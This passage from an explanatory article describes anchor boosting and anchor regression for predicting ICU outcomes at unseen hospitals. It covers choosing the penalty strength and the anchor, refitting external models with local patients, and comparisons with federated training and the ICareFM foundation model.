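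Suppose γ is 4 and two patients each have a residual of 0.5, but the mean residual is 0.2 in the first patient's database and −0.2 in the second's. The first patient's adjusted residual is 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1, and the second's is 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.1. The next tree will tend to raise predictions for patients like the first and slightly lower them for patients like the second, which brings the two databases' mean residuals closer together. The database label isn't one of the predictors, so the tree can make these adjustments only through the medical variables.

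Bühlmann had already proposed a version of anchor boosting without step 4. To see why this step matters, suppose a leaf contains exactly the cases from one database, all with a residual of 1. Their adjusted residuals all equal γ, but the right correction is still 1, so using the average adjusted residual as the leaf's value would overshoot by a factor of γ. Londschien and colleagues found that a version without step 4 failed to converge for γ of 50 or more, even when they added only a thousandth of each tree.

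For yes-or-no outcomes, anchor boosting replaces squared error with a loss based on the predicted probability, and the residual with the slope of that loss. Neither this version nor the squared-error version has the guarantee that linear anchor regression has. Trees do have a practical advantage at unusual hospitals, because their predictions stay constant beyond the range of the training data, while those of a linear rule can keep growing.

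### What the penalty gained

For creatinine, boosting with γ above 1 reduced the squared error by about 1% on the eICU, Swiss, older Boston and Chicago data, and by about 3% on the children's hospital data. Londschien and colleagues report no such gain on the other four targets. The linear version reduced the error by 1% to 3% on the Salzburg, Zigong and children's hospital data, and by less on the eICU and older Boston data.

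The metric for kidney injury was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model detects most events with few false alarms. Boosting with the penalty raised it by about 1% at some targets and 4% at the children's hospital. Results for lactate and circulatory failure were also mixed, with gains at some targets, often the three set aside.

All these gains come from plots of the error on the target's own test data against γ. They show what the penalty could achieve with a well-chosen γ, but an analyst without labels from the target would not know which value to choose. Taking the lowest point on a noisy curve also tends to overstate the gain.

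Outcomes are much harder to predict at some hospitals than at others, so a 1% gain at one is hard to compare with a 1% gain at another. Londschien and colleagues therefore express each external model's error as the number of patients from the target hospital that a typical local model needs to match it. To find this number, they train local models on 25, 35, 50 and more of the target hospital's patients, and repeat this 20 times.

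By this measure, the penalty roughly doubled the value of the boosted model on the older Boston records, and of the linear model on the eICU, Salzburg and Zigong data. A 1% gain can be worth this much because additional patients help less and less. If doubling the local data reduces the error by only 1%, any other change that reduces the error by 1% is worth as much as doubling the data.

At the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched the external models, with or without the penalty, so even the largest percentage gain amounted to few patients. Typical creatinine levels in children there are only about 50% to 60% of those in the training databases, so a model trained on adults is poorly suited to them.

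Londschien and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps most at the most dissimilar hospitals. The percentages for the children's hospital support this, but the results converted into patients support it less clearly. By that measure, boosting gained most on the older Boston records, which come from a hospital already in the training data. But those records include newborns, so they may differ from the training data more than their origin suggests.

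### Choosing γ and the anchor

Leaving out one training database at a time usually selected a γ between 1 and 4. Under the linear theorem, a γ of 4 protects against shifts up to twice as large as those among the training databases. That is reasonable for another general adult unit but too small for the three dissimilar targets. Minimising the worst error instead of the average doesn't solve the problem, because the database with the largest error may simply have the least predictable patients.

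Setting γ from knowledge of the likely shift is no easier, because in the linear models the best γ also depended on the ordinary penalty on coefficient size. When Londschien and colleagues made that penalty ten times stronger, the best γ fell by a factor of about ten. If it fell from 40 to 4, reading γ as a measure of shift size would imply that the target's shift had shrunk from 6.3 times the size of the training shifts to twice their size, although nothing at the hospital had changed. Londschien and colleagues know of no explanation for this pattern and saw no clear equivalent in the boosted models. In practice, an analyst has to tune γ and the coefficient penalty together.

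They also tried four kinds of anchor for predicting lactate:

- the database
- the database combined with the year, ward, insurance and type of admission
- the diagnosis codes
- the individual patient

With each of them, the linear method could reduce the error at Salzburg, Chicago and the children's hospital. Boosting showed a similar but noisier pattern.

The result for diagnosis codes is surprising because the theory requires an anchor that none of the other variables influence. Staff usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so the codes can depend on the organ failure that the model is meant to predict. Londschien and colleagues see the result as a sign that the method tolerates some violations of the theory's requirement, which would help analysts who have no better label. But diagnosis codes aren't safe anchors in general, as the example of dividing clinic A's patients by their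 test results shows.

### Refitting with local patients

The errors at new hospitals remained large even with the penalty, so Londschien and colleagues also studied what a hospital can do with a few labelled patients of its own. For a linear model, they choose the coefficients that minimise

sum of squared errors on the local patients + α × (squared distance from the external coefficients).

A large α keeps the refitted model close to the external one. Suppose a single predictor with variance 1 has a coefficient of 0.4 in the external model and 0.8 when fitted to the local data alone. If α is 100, the refitted coefficient is 0.48 with 25 local patients, 0.6 with 100 and 0.76 with 900, so the local data have more influence as they accumulate.

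For boosted trees, refitting keeps every question and changes only the values in the leaves. The method goes through the trees in order. For each leaf, it calculates the value that best fits the local patients, given the trees already refitted, and takes a weighted average of that value and the old one. If the old value is 0.2 with a weight of 0.8, and the local value is 0.6, the new value is 0.28. A leaf that no local patient reaches keeps its old value. This works with small samples because estimating a leaf's value takes fewer patients than finding a good question.

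The analyst chooses α, or the weight on the old values, by cross-validation on the local patients. The analyst chooses γ the same way, so the hospital no longer has to guess it from other hospitals' data.

### Three regimes

Londschien and colleagues plotted the error of each approach against the number of labelled local patients and found three regimes:

- **Very few local patients.** The external model does best unchanged, because refitting adds more noise than information.
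- **A moderate number.** Refitting the external model does best.
- **A large number.** A model trained only on local patients does best, and the external data add nothing.

The boundaries vary with the hospital and the outcome. For eICU, Switzerland, Amsterdam and both Boston databases, a purely local model needed about 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the unchanged external model, and the external data stopped helping at around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. Salzburg gained less from the external data, about as little as Chicago. At the children's hospital, a purely local model needed only about 100 patients to match the external one for predicting lactate or creatinine.

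Some of the higher figures are extrapolations, because Londschien and colleagues extended the curves beyond the number of patients available. Amsterdam, for instance, has fewer than 20,000 patients, so any figure for 50,000 patients there is an extrapolation.

Suppose a hospital has 500 labelled patients. In a general adult unit, a model trained on those patients alone will probably do worse than the external model, so refitting the external model is the natural choice. In a children's unit, a local model may already predict creatinine better than the external one.

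Other studies have found broadly similar results. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, a local model trained on 2,400 patients at the largest test hospital had an AUC of 0.796, still below the external model's 0.849. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested models transferred between a Dresden hospital and MIMIC-IV. Local models generally did better once there were enough local data. Simpler models transferred better than complex ones and needed fewer local patients, so a hospital with a small dataset should try a simple local model before adopting a complex external one.

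Refitting requires a model trained elsewhere, and hospitals often can't share patient records. Federated training lets them train a common model without moving the records. MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* describes a study of 122,251 intensive care hospitalisations in three US health systems. In that study, federated training retained most of the performance of training on pooled records.

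### More data instead of a penalty

Burger, Chopard and colleagues try to improve transfer through scale in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (preview 2025, full version April 2026). According to the abstract, their network, ICareFM, learned from 650,000 stays in the United States, Europe and China. It trains by predicting when events will happen, which requires no labels from doctors. It can make predictions at unseen hospitals and for new tasks, and it consistently outperformed conventional models and earlier foundation models.

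Londschien and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report that ICareFM's performance follows a square-root law, in which quadrupling the external data improves predictions at a new hospital about as much as doubling the local data. If the external records are worth 5,000 local patients, four times as many would be worth about 10,000. Londschien and colleagues also report that ICareFM without local training was worth several thousand local patients, similar to their own result for most of the training databases.

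A later test suggests that external data can remain useful at larger local sample sizes than the three regimes imply. Moritz Fuchs described an evaluation at Robert Bosch Krankenhaus, a German hospital, in a talk that CAIM (2026), a centre at the Medical University of Vienna, announced for August 2026. A version of ICareFM adapted to the hospital outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 stays, whereas Londschien and colleagues had found that external data stopped helping at 10,000 to 50,000 patients. The comparison is loose because the hospitals and tasks differ, but the point at which external data stops helping probably depends on the quality of the external model as well as on the hospital. A hospital should therefore recheck that point when a better model appears.

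### Does invariance explain the gains?

The experiments show that the penalty can reduce errors at new hospitals, but not that it does so by making the model rely less on relationships that vary between hospitals.

The anchor penalty may work partly as a general restraint on the model. With the patient as the anchor, the method penalises each patient's average error over the stay. Every patient belongs to one database, so this still covers differences between databases, but it also covers all the differences between patients in the same unit. The penalty still helped at the same three targets, as it did with diagnosis codes. In the linear models, strengthening either the anchor penalty or the ordinary penalty reduced the need for the other, which fits this explanation.

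The theorem can't show whether invariance is responsible either, because it assumes equal noise in every domain, and Londschien and colleagues point out that prediction is much harder at some hospitals than at others. The change in each predictor's influence as γ rises would be more direct evidence. If invariance is responsible, predictors that depend on policy, such as vasopressor treatment, should lose influence, while measurements with a stable meaning should keep theirs. The reported results are prediction errors, which don't show whether this happened.

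The two studies also differ too much to show that anchor methods work better than REx and Group DRO. Rockenschaub and colleagues used neural networks on four databases and chose every setting without looking at the target. Londschien and colleagues used linear models and trees on nine databases, and measured the gains over a range of γ on the target's data. A fair comparison would run all the methods on the same nine databases, with the same kind of model and every setting fixed before the final test.
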